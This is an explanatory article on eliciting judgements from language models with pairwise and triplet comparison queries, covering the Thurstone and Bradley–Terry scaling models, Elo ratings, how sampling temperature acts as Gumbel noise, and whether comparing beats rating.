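# Eliciting judgements from AI models with pairwise and triplet comparisons

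## What a comparison query asks of a model

A comparison query, such as "Which of these two essays is better?", is a question that a respondent answers by choosing among items rather than by giving a number, such as a score from 1 to 10. Psychologists have put such questions to people for about a century, and researchers now put them to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which continue a text one small piece at a time. A single choice reveals little, but several thousand choices over the same items can yield a numerical scale, or a map on which similar items lie close together. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only the model's answers, since the companies behind many of the strongest models do not let outsiders read the numbers inside them.

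### Four forms of the question

A pairwise comparison has two items. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models two short descriptions of the world from a list that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply.

In an anchored triplet comparison, a model is given an anchor item and two others, and chooses which of the two is more similar to the anchor. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 such answers from each of 77 open-weight models. With three of their 128 concepts filled in as an example, their question reads: "Which item is most similar to lion: banjo or car?" They drew the triplets at random,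 so many of the real questions must also have offered two options that had little in common with the anchor.

An odd-one-out query also has three items but no anchor, and asks which item is least like the other two. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) described three everyday objects to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and asked "which one in the triplet is the odd-one-out?" *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an earlier study of human judgements, gives the example of abacus, beetle and bison.

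The quadruplet query compares two pairs. Raychaudhury, Esmailpour and colleagues (2026), in *Metric k-clustering using only Weak Comparison Oracles*, word it as "Is A closer to B, or is C closer to D?" and name a language model as a natural source of answers. An invented example is "Are a violin and a cello more alike than a lake and a pond?"

The three similarity questions are closely related. Write $d(A,B)$ for how dissimilar A and B are. A quadruplet answer gives $d(A,B) < d(C,D)$. If the two pairs share an item, this becomes $d(A,B) < d(A,D)$, which is an anchored triplet with A as the anchor. An odd-one-out answer contains more information. *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons* (2016) points out that naming A as the outlier among A, B and C amounts to two triplet statements, $d(B,C) < d(B,A)$ and $d(C,B) < d(C,A)$. It leaves open whether A is closer to B or to C. Studdiford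 and colleagues found that the anchored and odd-one-out framings gave comparable maps, so their description of the framings as equivalent holds for the maps but not for what a single answer contains.

The third item also affects which two items seem most alike. A person may well pair tomato with milk when the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* treats this as an advantage, because the changing third item stands in for the many situations in which someone might encounter a tomato.

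A practical difficulty with all these forms is that the number of possible questions grows much faster than the number of items. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of $n$ items, and *Near-Optimal Comparison Based Clustering* (2020) notes that the number of triplets grows as $n^3$ and the number of quadruplets as $n^4$. Du and colleagues used 1,854 objects, which allow 1.06 billion different triplets, and collected answers to 4.7 million of them, or about 0.44%.

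### Which judgements have a right answer

Researchers use pairwise and triplet comparisons to elicit quite different kinds of judgement. The conclusions they can draw depend a good deal on whether evidence other than the model's answers could show an answer to be wrong.

Factual comparisons are the easy case because the answers can be checked. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" across ten attributes, from city populations to the hotness of peppers. It also asked each model for the figures themselves. Checking both kinds of answer against true values from the public database Wikidata made it possible to distinguish models that lacked the relevant knowledge from models that had it but didn't use it. Models often chose the wrong item even though their own estimates put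 the two in the right order.

Other attributes, such as the sweetness of foods, come in degrees but lack an official figure. *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (2024) considers sweetness alongside the population of countries. Most people would presumably agree that honey is sweeter than bread, but fewer would agree about figs and dates. For questions of quality, such as "which essay is better?", the closest thing to an answer key is the verdict of human judges. Disagreement with a panel of examiners does not by itself prove a model wrong.

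Comparisons of confidence are a less obvious case. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025), the model sees two questions with its own answers and picks the question it is more confident it answered correctly. There is no reference for how confident a model should be, but the questions themselves have right answers, so a researcher can check whether the model tended to answer correctly the questions that win most of their comparisons. This check works only across many comparisons, because when both answers in a pair are right, or both wrong, the researcher can't tell from that pair whether the model chose well.

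A preference question, such as the one from Mazeika and colleagues, has no factually correct answer. The available tests measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, but even perfectly consistent answers can be objectionable.

Similarity has no single right answer, but human answers offer a rough benchmark. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from 5,301 people. They disagreed often enough that no predictor of their choices could be right more than about 67% of the time, while guessing would be right 33% of the time. A model that matches 60% of human choices is therefore doing much better than it sounds. A model that departs from the human majority is also not necessarily wrong. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tentatively suggests, from a few examples, that people sometimes go by association and pair *cat* with *meow*,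 while language models more often go by type and pair *cat* with *rat*. Both seem reasonable readings of "similar".

### From lifted weights to language models

In a group of papers from 1927, Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, showed that one can measure something without an answer key. The psychophysics of his day dealt with physical quantities. An experimenter handed someone two cylinders of known weight, asked which was heavier, and counted the correct replies. Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* describes the judgement in this tradition as depending on the physical difference between the two stimuli and on the person's ability to discriminate between them.

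Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* gives a formula that turns the proportion of times one item beats another into a distance on a scale, without using grams or any other external unit. The formula therefore applies to handwriting samples or opinions as well as to weights. Thurstone explains in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that, because the physical magnitudes are not used, there is no objective criterion for the correctness of a single judgement, and the proportions are "merely proportions of similar judgments".

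*The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* reports an experiment in which Thurstone gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences. They had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they were half guessing, and 75.4% judged forgery more serious than bootlegging. Thurstone said that he was measuring seriousness as these students judged it, and that they might be quite wrong by some other standard. He also thought his problem was harder than the one psychophysicists faced. They knew the stimuli and wanted to learn how finely people discriminate, whereas he had only the students' choices, from which he had to infer both how serious each offence seemed and how finely the students discriminated between offences.

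Machine learning took up comparisons much later. *Classification from Triplet Comparison Data* (2019) traces the study of triplets in that field to work by Schultz and Joachims in 2004, and names search engine query logs as one ready source of them. In *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) asked paid online workers questions of the form "is object a more similar to b or to c?" and used an algorithm to pick each new question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. Comparisons also came to be used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between outputs, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts those choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing such a reward model with whatever values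 the language model itself has. The reward model summarises people's choices, whereas a comparison query put to the language model elicits that model's own answer.

Language models are in one respect better suited to Thurstone's theory than his students were. He derived the law for a single observer who judges the same pair repeatedly, with slight fluctuations between occasions. The 266 students each judged a pair once, and Thurstone conceded that treating them as one fluctuating observer was a weak point in his argument. A model can judge the same pair in a hundred separate conversations without the memory of earlier replies that a person would have.

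### How a model produces its answer

Whether those hundred replies vary, and by how much, depends on how a language model generates text. The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a higher logit makes that token likelier to come next. Suppose that the prompt permits only "A" or "B", and ignore all other tokens. The probability of "A" is then

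$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two logits and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. The software draws the next token at random with these probabilities.

Temperature strongly affects how often a model chooses each answer. Suppose the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1. The model then answers "A" with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. At 0.01 it answers "A" almost always. The items and the model are the same in each case, so readers can conclude very little from a report that a model chose A in 88% of trials unless they also know the temperature.

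Repeated sampling can estimate the probability from text alone. In the example, a hundred draws at a temperature of 1 would give "A" about 73 times, give or take four or five. Mazeika and colleagues estimate their choice probabilities this way, pooling the draws over both orders of the two options because the order can affect the answer. Studdiford and colleagues instead kept each model's default settings and spread their questions over many randomly drawn triplets. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest logit, so repeating a question should add nothing, and a wrong answer will stay wrong. Raychaudhury and colleagues assume this kind of error in their theory, where each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong and repeating the question always returns the same reply.

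In practice, a low temperature does not guarantee a repeatable answer. Du and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01 and repeated each of 1,000 triplets between 14 and 25 times with the same prompt. From the consistency of the replies, they calculated that no predictor could get more than about 65% of GPT-3.5's single answers right, or 74% for Google's Gemini Pro Vision. That is far more variation than the formula predicts at that temperature. Near-ties between logits could explain some of it, as could small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers.

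The model replies in text, which researchers must convert into a choice. Du and colleagues searched the first sentence of each reply for the name of an object, Gemini declined to answer about some images, and Lehmann and colleagues discarded every case in which a model gave no valid reply. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The logits for the final "A" or "B" then depend on the reasoning produced in that run, so the formula describes only the last step. Estimating the overall probability requires running the whole process repeatedly.

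### How much of the model a researcher can see

Researchers work with three levels of access. At the lowest level, they see only the model's text and must estimate probabilities by sampling replies and counting them. At the second, some providers also return token probabilities, often only for the few most likely tokens. If the model answers without reasoning first, one request can then replace a hundred samples. At the third, researchers have the full weights, the numbers fixed by training, and can also read the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while it processes a prompt. Black-box access refers to the first two levels. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as examples of models whose makers do not provide complete access.

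*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) reports that simple linear classifiers, using only what models output, could often tell models of different sizes apart almost perfectly. This can help catch a provider who has quietly substituted a cheaper model. But telling models apart is a much weaker result than describing what goes on inside them.

Researchers sometimes rely on a model's answers even when its weights are open. Studdiford and colleagues could have read the activations of all 77 of their models but chose not to, because no general method exists for finding which part of a model holds its knowledge of concepts across different designs, and because giving people and models the same test makes for a fairer comparison. Open weights also let researchers check a model's answers against its internals. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) did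 this for eight models, using more than 17.5 million trials, and found that choices from a fixed list of words matched the models' internal similarities substantially better than free word association did.

A researcher who has collected such answers still has three questions to settle. The first is whether the choices justify a scale that only ranks the items, or one that also gives distances between them and probabilities that match observed frequencies. The second is how much information each comparison provides, which becomes pressing when there are a billion possible triplets and every reply costs money. The third and hardest is what can be inferred about the model from the resulting scale. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) holds that methods for inferring mental representations from similarity judgements work "just as easily" on language models as on people. This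 is clearly true of asking the questions but much less clearly true of interpreting the answers, since psychologists have long disputed, as the paper acknowledges, whether points in a space can represent even people's similarity judgements.

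## How choices become a numerical scale

Suppose a language model picks essay A over essay B in 7 of 10 trials, and B over C in 8 of 10. These counts rank the essays, but they do not show how far apart the essays are or how often A would beat C. Estimating either requires an assumption about why the same question gets different answers on different occasions. Researchers usually assume that each item has a fixed, unobserved latent score, that random noise shifts this score up or down in every comparison, and that the respondent chooses the item with the higher noisy score. This is a random-utility model, and common versions differ mainly in the noise distribution they assume.

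### Normal noise and the Thurstone model

Thurstone took the noise to be normal, the familiar bell curve. On each occasion item $x$ has a momentary value $U_x$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The respondent chooses $x$ over $y$ when $U_x - U_y$ is above zero. If the two values are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean $\mu_x - \mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. It follows that

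$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Thurstone's full law also has a term for correlation between the two values, which this version sets to zero.

The formula is easiest to use if every item has the same variance. The researcher can then choose the unit of the scale so that $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 = 1$, and the probability becomes $\Phi(\mu_x - \mu_y)$. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to a win rate gives the distance between the two items. A win rate of 50% corresponds to a distance of 0, 70% to 0.52 and 84% to 1.

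With unequal variances, a very noisy item has win rates closer to one half against every opponent. In an invented example, B and C have means of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, while A has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 3.5. A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, but A beats C only 77% of the time, even though A's mean is further above C's than B's is. The equal-variance version cannot reproduce this pattern, because a wider gap between means always gives a higher win rate in that version.

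Mazeika and colleagues fitted the version with a separate variance for each item to the choices of 23 language models among 500 described outcomes. This version needs more data because it has $2n-2$ free parameters for $n$ items, whereas the equal-variance model has $n-1$. Three items give only three win rates, too few to determine four parameters. Four items give six win rates for six parameters, which leaves none to check the fit. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, far more than the 998 parameters, although each variance still depends only on the comparisons in which that outcome appeared. A large fitted variance could mean that the language model's valuation of an outcome is unsteady. But because Mazeika and colleagues pooled both orders of the options, it could also mean that the replies about that outcome depended heavily on the order, which would pull the win rates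 towards one half as well.

### Two routes to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is the other standard choice and is more common in machine learning. Ernst Zermelo published it in the 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to arrive at it, two of which matter most for language models.

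One route starts from a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, the choice axiom. Let $p_M(i)$ be the probability that a respondent chooses item $i$ from a menu $M$. The axiom states that for any smaller menu $S$ taken from $M$,

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_M(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_M(k)}$$

In other words, taking options away does not change the ratio between the probabilities of those that remain. If a respondent picks three essays 60%, 30% and 10% of the time (invented figures), removing the third should leave the first two at 2 to 1, or 67% and 33%. Now give each item a strength $v_i$ proportional to $p_M(i)$, write $s_i = \ln v_i$ for its latent score, and let $S$ contain only $i$ and $j$. The axiom becomes

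$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$. The log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing $i$ to the probability of choosing $j$, equal $s_i - s_j$.

The axiom is a strong assumption. If the third essay were a near-copy of the first, we would expect it to draw most of its support from the first, so removing it would change the ratio between the other two. Language models often violate the axiom. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that adding a plainly worse third investment often shifted the odds between the original two. A researcher who asks only pairwise questions does not need the axiom to hold for larger menus, but does need one of its consequences, that the odds of A over C equal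 the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

The second route keeps Thurstone's picture of noisy scores and changes the noise. Let $U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$, where each $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $\varepsilon$ is $F(\varepsilon) = \exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. Item $i$ beats $j$ when $\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + s_i - s_j$. For a given $\varepsilon_i$ this has probability $F(\varepsilon_i + s_i - s_j)$, and averaging over all values of $\varepsilon_i$ gives

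$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon} \exp(-e^{-\varepsilon}) \, \exp\left(-e^{-\varepsilon} e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right) d\varepsilon$$

Substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$ reduces this to the integral of $\exp(-t(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}))$ from zero to infinity, which is $1/(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$, the same formula as before.

Hamilton and colleagues recount a psychological argument for Gumbel noise that Thompson and Singh made in 1967. They assumed that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation reflects the average of these stimuli, its distribution tends towards the normal, which gives the Thurstone model. If it reflects the strongest stimulus, its distribution tends, for many kinds of stimulus, towards the Gumbel, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. It would be hard to tell from a person's choices which account is closer to the truth.

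### A worked example

The choice of noise distribution usually matters little, as the invented counts from the start of this section illustrate. A beat B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and B beat C in 8 of 10. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds are 7/3 for A over B and 4 for B over C. Their product gives odds of 28/3 for A over C, a probability of 0.903. Under equal-variance Thurstone, the distances are $\Phi^{-1}(0.7) = 0.524$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) = 0.842$. They add up to 1.366, which gives A a probability of $\Phi(1.366) = 0.914$ of beating C.

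| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (invented) | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Bradley–Terry score gap | 0.847 | 1.386 | 2.234 |
| Bradley–Terry probability | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Thurstone score gap | 0.524 | 0.842 | 1.366 |
| Thurstone probability | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.914 |

Suppose A beats C in 9 of 10 comparisons. Both predictions are close to this result. Bradley–Terry is closer, but that isn't evidence for it, because a win rate measured over ten comparisons has a standard error of about 0.095 when the true rate is 0.9. This is almost nine times the difference between the two predictions. Even if the other two win rates were known perfectly, it would take roughly 2,800 comparisons of A with C to make that difference twice the standard error. Those rates are also uncertain, and with only ten comparisons behind each, an approximate 95% interval for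 the Bradley–Terry prediction runs from 0.54 to 0.99.

Hamilton and colleagues report that fits of the two models are usually very similar. Their predictions differ more at the extremes. If C also beats a fourth essay, D, in 8 of 10 comparisons, Bradley–Terry predicts that A would lose to D 2.6% of the time, while Thurstone predicts 1.4%. This difference matters when estimating the probability of a rare upset, but not when only a ranking is needed.

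### Fitting many comparisons at once

In the example, the gaps could come from two of the three pairs. With all three, or with thousands of pairs, the win rates will not agree exactly with any set of scores, and the researcher looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$. If the comparisons are independent, the logarithm of the probability of the whole record, the log-likelihood, is

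$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \ln \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $s_i$ is the number of comparisons that $i$ won minus the number predicted from the scores. At the maximum every slope is zero, so each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. In the example, A won 16 comparisons, B won 11 and C won 3. The best-fitting scores reproduce those totals, giving probabilities of 0.698 that A beats B, 0.798 that B beats C and 0.902 that A beats C.

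For a fixed schedule of comparisons, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. If a respondent chose A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing all three answers would not change any item's total or score. Researchers therefore can't detect circular preferences from the fitted scores alone and have to check the individual pairs.

The log-likelihood has a single peak, and Zermelo already had a simple way to climb it. Start with any positive strengths $v_i$ and repeatedly replace each with

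$$v_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})/(v_i + v_j)}$$

which is the item's wins divided by its comparisons, with each comparison weighted by the current strengths. Starting from strengths of 1, the first pass in the example gives 1.6 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.3 for C, and further passes spread them out. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the update and reached the same answer more than a hundred times faster in some cases. The speed comes with a condition that is easy to miss when writing the code. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that Newman's version needs to update the strengths one after another, using each new value at once. If a program updates them all simultaneously, it may never settle.

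Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, avoid the joint fit altogether. After each comparison of $i$ with $j$, the rating $R_i$ changes according to

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}, \qquad R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(y_i - E_i)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ sets the size of the step. $R_j$ moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The minus sign in the exponent is what makes the higher-rated item the favourite. *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, which used Elo to turn comparisons of confidence into scores, prints the formula with this sign reversed, although its algorithm has it right.

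The Elo expected score $E_i$ is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability if $R_i = 400 s_i/\ln 10$, or about 174 times the latent score. A lead of 400 points then means odds of 10 to 1. The slope of the log-likelihood for a single comparison is $y_i - E_i$, so each Elo update is a small step that makes the latest result more likely. With $K$ at 32, an item that beats an equal gains 16 points, and one that beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains 24. Because $K$ stays fixed, the ratings keep moving and depend somewhat on the order of the results. That suits chess players, whose ability changes over the years, but the joint fit seems better for a language model with fixed weights when all the comparisons have already been collected.

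### What the comparisons leave undetermined

No number of answers can determine the zero point of the scale, because the models use only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so researchers set the zero by convention. Newman sets the average score to zero, so the strength $v_i$ is the odds that $i$ beats an average item. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) instead makes the strengths sum to 1. Under Newman's convention, a positive score means only that an item is above the average of its set. The best of twenty bad essays will therefore have a positive score, and so will the least bad of twenty outcomes that a language model would reject if it could.

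The unit is just as arbitrary. In the Thurstone formula, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bradley–Terry has no $\sigma$ in its formula because it fixes the scale of the Gumbel noise at 1. Score gaps are therefore always relative to the noise. If two respondents hold the same underlying opinions but one answers more consistently, that respondent's scores will be further apart. The ratio of two gaps is more meaningful, since the unit cancels, but it still depends a little on the assumed noise distribution. In the worked example, the second gap is 1.64 times the first under Bradley–Terry and 1.60 times under Thurstone.

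Some sets of comparisons leave more than this undetermined. Suppose a researcher compares essays with essays and poems with poems, but never an essay with a poem. The answers may fix every gap within each group, yet the researcher can move all the poems up or down the scale relative to the essays without changing the fit. One comparison between the groups connects them but still doesn't determine the distance between them. If the essay wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the essays move further above the poems, and it never reaches a maximum.

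The exact condition is stricter than connectedness. It concerns a graph with an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten. Han and colleagues state that finite and unique estimates exist if and only if this graph is strongly connected, which means that however one divides the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other.

### A judge that never varies

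A language model that always gives the same answer violates this condition. If it prefers A to B in 10 of 10 trials, the likelihood is $p^{10}$, where $p$ is the probability of A over B. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the scores grows, from 0.62 at a gap of 3 to 0.94 at 5 and 0.9995 at 10, so no finite gap maximizes it. An item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score, and one that loses them all gets minus infinity. The Thurstone model has the same problem.

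Unanimous choices are common with language models, since at a temperature of zero the model should give the same answer every time it sees a given pair. If those answers also put all the items in one consistent order, every gap between scores is infinite, so the comparisons give a ranking but no distances. If some answers contradict each other across pairs, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the scores may be finite. They then measure how far the contradictions reach up and down the ranking, not how often the model changes its answer to a given pair.

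The usual repair is a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before any data come in. Newman suggests treating every probability of beating an average item as equally likely in advance, from 0 to 1. For the latent score this gives the density

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{(1 + e^{s})(1 + e^{-s})}$$

which is also the probability of one win and one loss against an item with a score of zero. The prior thus has the same effect as giving every item one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average opponent. No item then has a perfect record, and all the scores are finite. In the example of 10 wins out of 10, the estimated probability of A over B falls from 1 to 0.94. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* used another common repair in its Bradley–Terry fits, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores, which amounts to a normal prior centred on zero.

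A prior can mislead because it produces estimates even where there are no data. It will place the essays and the poems on one scale, with both groups centred on zero, even if nobody ever compared an essay with a poem. Repeating a comparison that always has the same winner also makes the estimate more extreme. With 100 wins out of 100, the same prior gives 0.99, compared with 0.94 for 10 out of 10. This is appropriate if the replies were independent draws. But if the temperature was zero, the last ninety replies were probably copies of the first ten and added no information, so the increase reflects only the number of repetitions.

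### Temperature as the noise

For people, Gumbel noise is a convenient guess. For a language model that answers with a single token, Buchanan and Foster prove that it describes the sampling exactly. The software chooses each token with a probability given by the softmax rule, which extends the two-answer formula for "A" and "B" to the whole vocabulary:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

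Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The claim is that we get the same probabilities if we add noise $T\varepsilon_i$ to each logit, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard Gumbel draws, and pick the token with the highest total.

The proof repeats the earlier integral with more competitors. Token $i$ comes out on top if $\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + (z_i - z_j)/T$ for every other token $j$. For a given $\varepsilon_i$, the noise terms are independent, so the probability of this is the product of the factors $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon_i} e^{(z_j - z_i)/T})$. Multiplying by the density of $\varepsilon_i$ supplies the one missing factor, that for $j = i$. With $t = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ the average becomes

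$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Ct}\,dt = \frac{1}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_j e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}$$

and $1/C$ is the softmax rule. Sampling a token is therefore a random-utility model in which the logits are the scores and the temperature is the scale of the noise. The software doesn't have to add any Gumbel noise for this to hold. It can pick the token with one random number, since only the resulting probabilities matter.

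The result requires sampling from the full distribution. Many services offer a setting called top-p, which discards unlikely tokens before sampling. With top-p at 0.9, a language model that gives "A" a probability of 0.95 will never answer "B". The researcher sees only "A" answers and gets an infinite score, although the logits differ by only about 3.

Because of this equivalence, if a researcher fits Bradley–Terry to repeated answers to one prompt, the estimated gap between the two options is $(z_A - z_B)/T$, so halving the temperature doubles the gap. Disagreement among Thurstone's students about two offences reflected something about how they judged them, whereas repeated single-token answers to a fixed prompt have essentially the same logits and vary because of sampling at a temperature the operator chose. A wide gap therefore shows strong preference only relative to that temperature.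 Buchanan and Foster point out that if a provider does not disclose the temperature, nobody can separate it from the scale of the underlying preferences. Ratios of gaps do not depend on the temperature, because it cancels.

If a provider returns token probabilities, calculating the logit gap from them avoids most infinite scores. A language model that answers "A" 100 times out of 100 might have a logit gap of 6 or 16, and it is hard to tell which from the counts but possible from the probabilities.

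The proof does not show that the logits are the language model's utilities, the stable values it places on the items. It applies to one prompt at a time and holds for any logits, including those of a language model that gives nonsensical answers. The logits also belong to the letters "A" and "B", which stand for different items in each new question. Suppose the first-named item's letter has a logit one higher than the other letter's in each of three prompts, which compare X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X. Each prompt fits the softmax rule perfectly, but no three scores can produce those gaps, because each item would have to score higher than itself.

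A, B and C fit on a single scale only if the logit gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Each pair is compared in a separate prompt, and the softmax rule does not guarantee that the gaps add up this way, so Buchanan and Foster treat it as a hypothesis to test. They write each logit as $\kappa V_i$ plus a term common to all tokens in the prompt, where $V_i$ is the utility and $\kappa$ converts utility into logits. The common term cancels within a prompt, but gaps from different prompts are comparable only if $\kappa$ stays the same. For Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, their estimate of $\kappa$ fell from 0.31 to 0.19 when they reworded the question about the same investments. Under the second wording, an extra percentage point of expected return, with the risk term held constant, moved the logits about 40% less. A researcher who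 used each wording for half of the comparisons would therefore mix two units on one scale.

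## Whether comparing gives better judgements than rating

A researcher who wants scores for a set of essays could skip the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models and ask judges to rate each essay from 1 to 10. The usual argument for comparing instead is that judges use number scales inconsistently, so one teacher's 7 is another teacher's 5. A strict teacher and a lenient one can still agree that essay A is better than essay B without sharing a scale, so comparisons should contain less error than ratings.

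The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Comparing can introduce its own errors, such as a tendency to choose whichever item comes first. It also gives less information per answer, since a rating from 1 to 10 can contain up to 3.3 bits and a choice between two items at most one. Comparing is better only if it reduces error enough to make up for this loss, and whether it does may differ between people and language models.

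### Errors in human ratings and comparisons

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 workers for each task. Some workers entered a number for every question, such as the distance between two cities. Others saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. To make the two formats comparable, the researchers turned each worker's numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

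| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
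| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no right answers, so for these two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing had a lower error than rating in all seven tasks and took less time, although for taglines the difference in error was only two percentage points.

Ratings can be the worse choice even though anyone can turn them into an order afterwards. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the contrary view assumes the same kind of random error in both formats, and the table shows that this assumption fails for people. Differences in strictness between judges, the usual explanation for the advantage of comparing, can't fully explain the result. Shah and colleagues compared numbers from the same worker, so a worker who overestimated every distance by 200 miles would lose nothing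 in the conversion, yet comparing still had the lower error. They suggest that people do not compare two things by first estimating a number for each.

### How much less noise a comparison needs

A lower error per answer does not settle the matter, because each comparison also contains less information. Shah and colleagues modelled this trade-off. Item $j$ has a true score $w_j$ between $-B$ and $B$. A rating is $w_j$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison of $i$ with $j$ gives only the sign of $w_i - w_j$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, which is the equal-variance Thurstone model. Suppose that a researcher spreads $n$ answers evenly, either over $d$ items or over all their pairs. If $n$ is large enough, the smallest average squared error per item that any method can guarantee in the worst case is

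$$R_{\text{rating}} = \frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \le R_{\text{comparison}} \le \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$. Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$, so the better format depends on the noise and not on how many answers the researcher collects.

The theorem's constants are too far apart to locate the threshold. $\kappa$ is always below 1/4, and even at that limit, the theorem guarantees better results from comparisons only if ratings are about nine times as noisy, and better results from ratings only if comparisons are about seventy times as noisy.

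For a large set of items with nearly equal scores, and with many answers, the estimated gap between two items has a variance of about $2d\sigma_c^2/n$ from ratings and $\pi d\sigma_o^2/(2n)$ from comparisons. Comparisons are therefore better if $\sigma_o$ is less than about $1.13\,\sigma_c$. If a judge compared two items by privately rating each and choosing the higher, $\sigma_o$ would be $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, or about $1.41\,\sigma_c$, and the researcher would do better to collect the ratings. Seeing the items side by side has to reduce $\sigma_o$ by at least 20% from this value before comparisons are better. When scores are far apart, the reduction has to be larger, because the outcome of a comparison is easy to predict and so gives little information.

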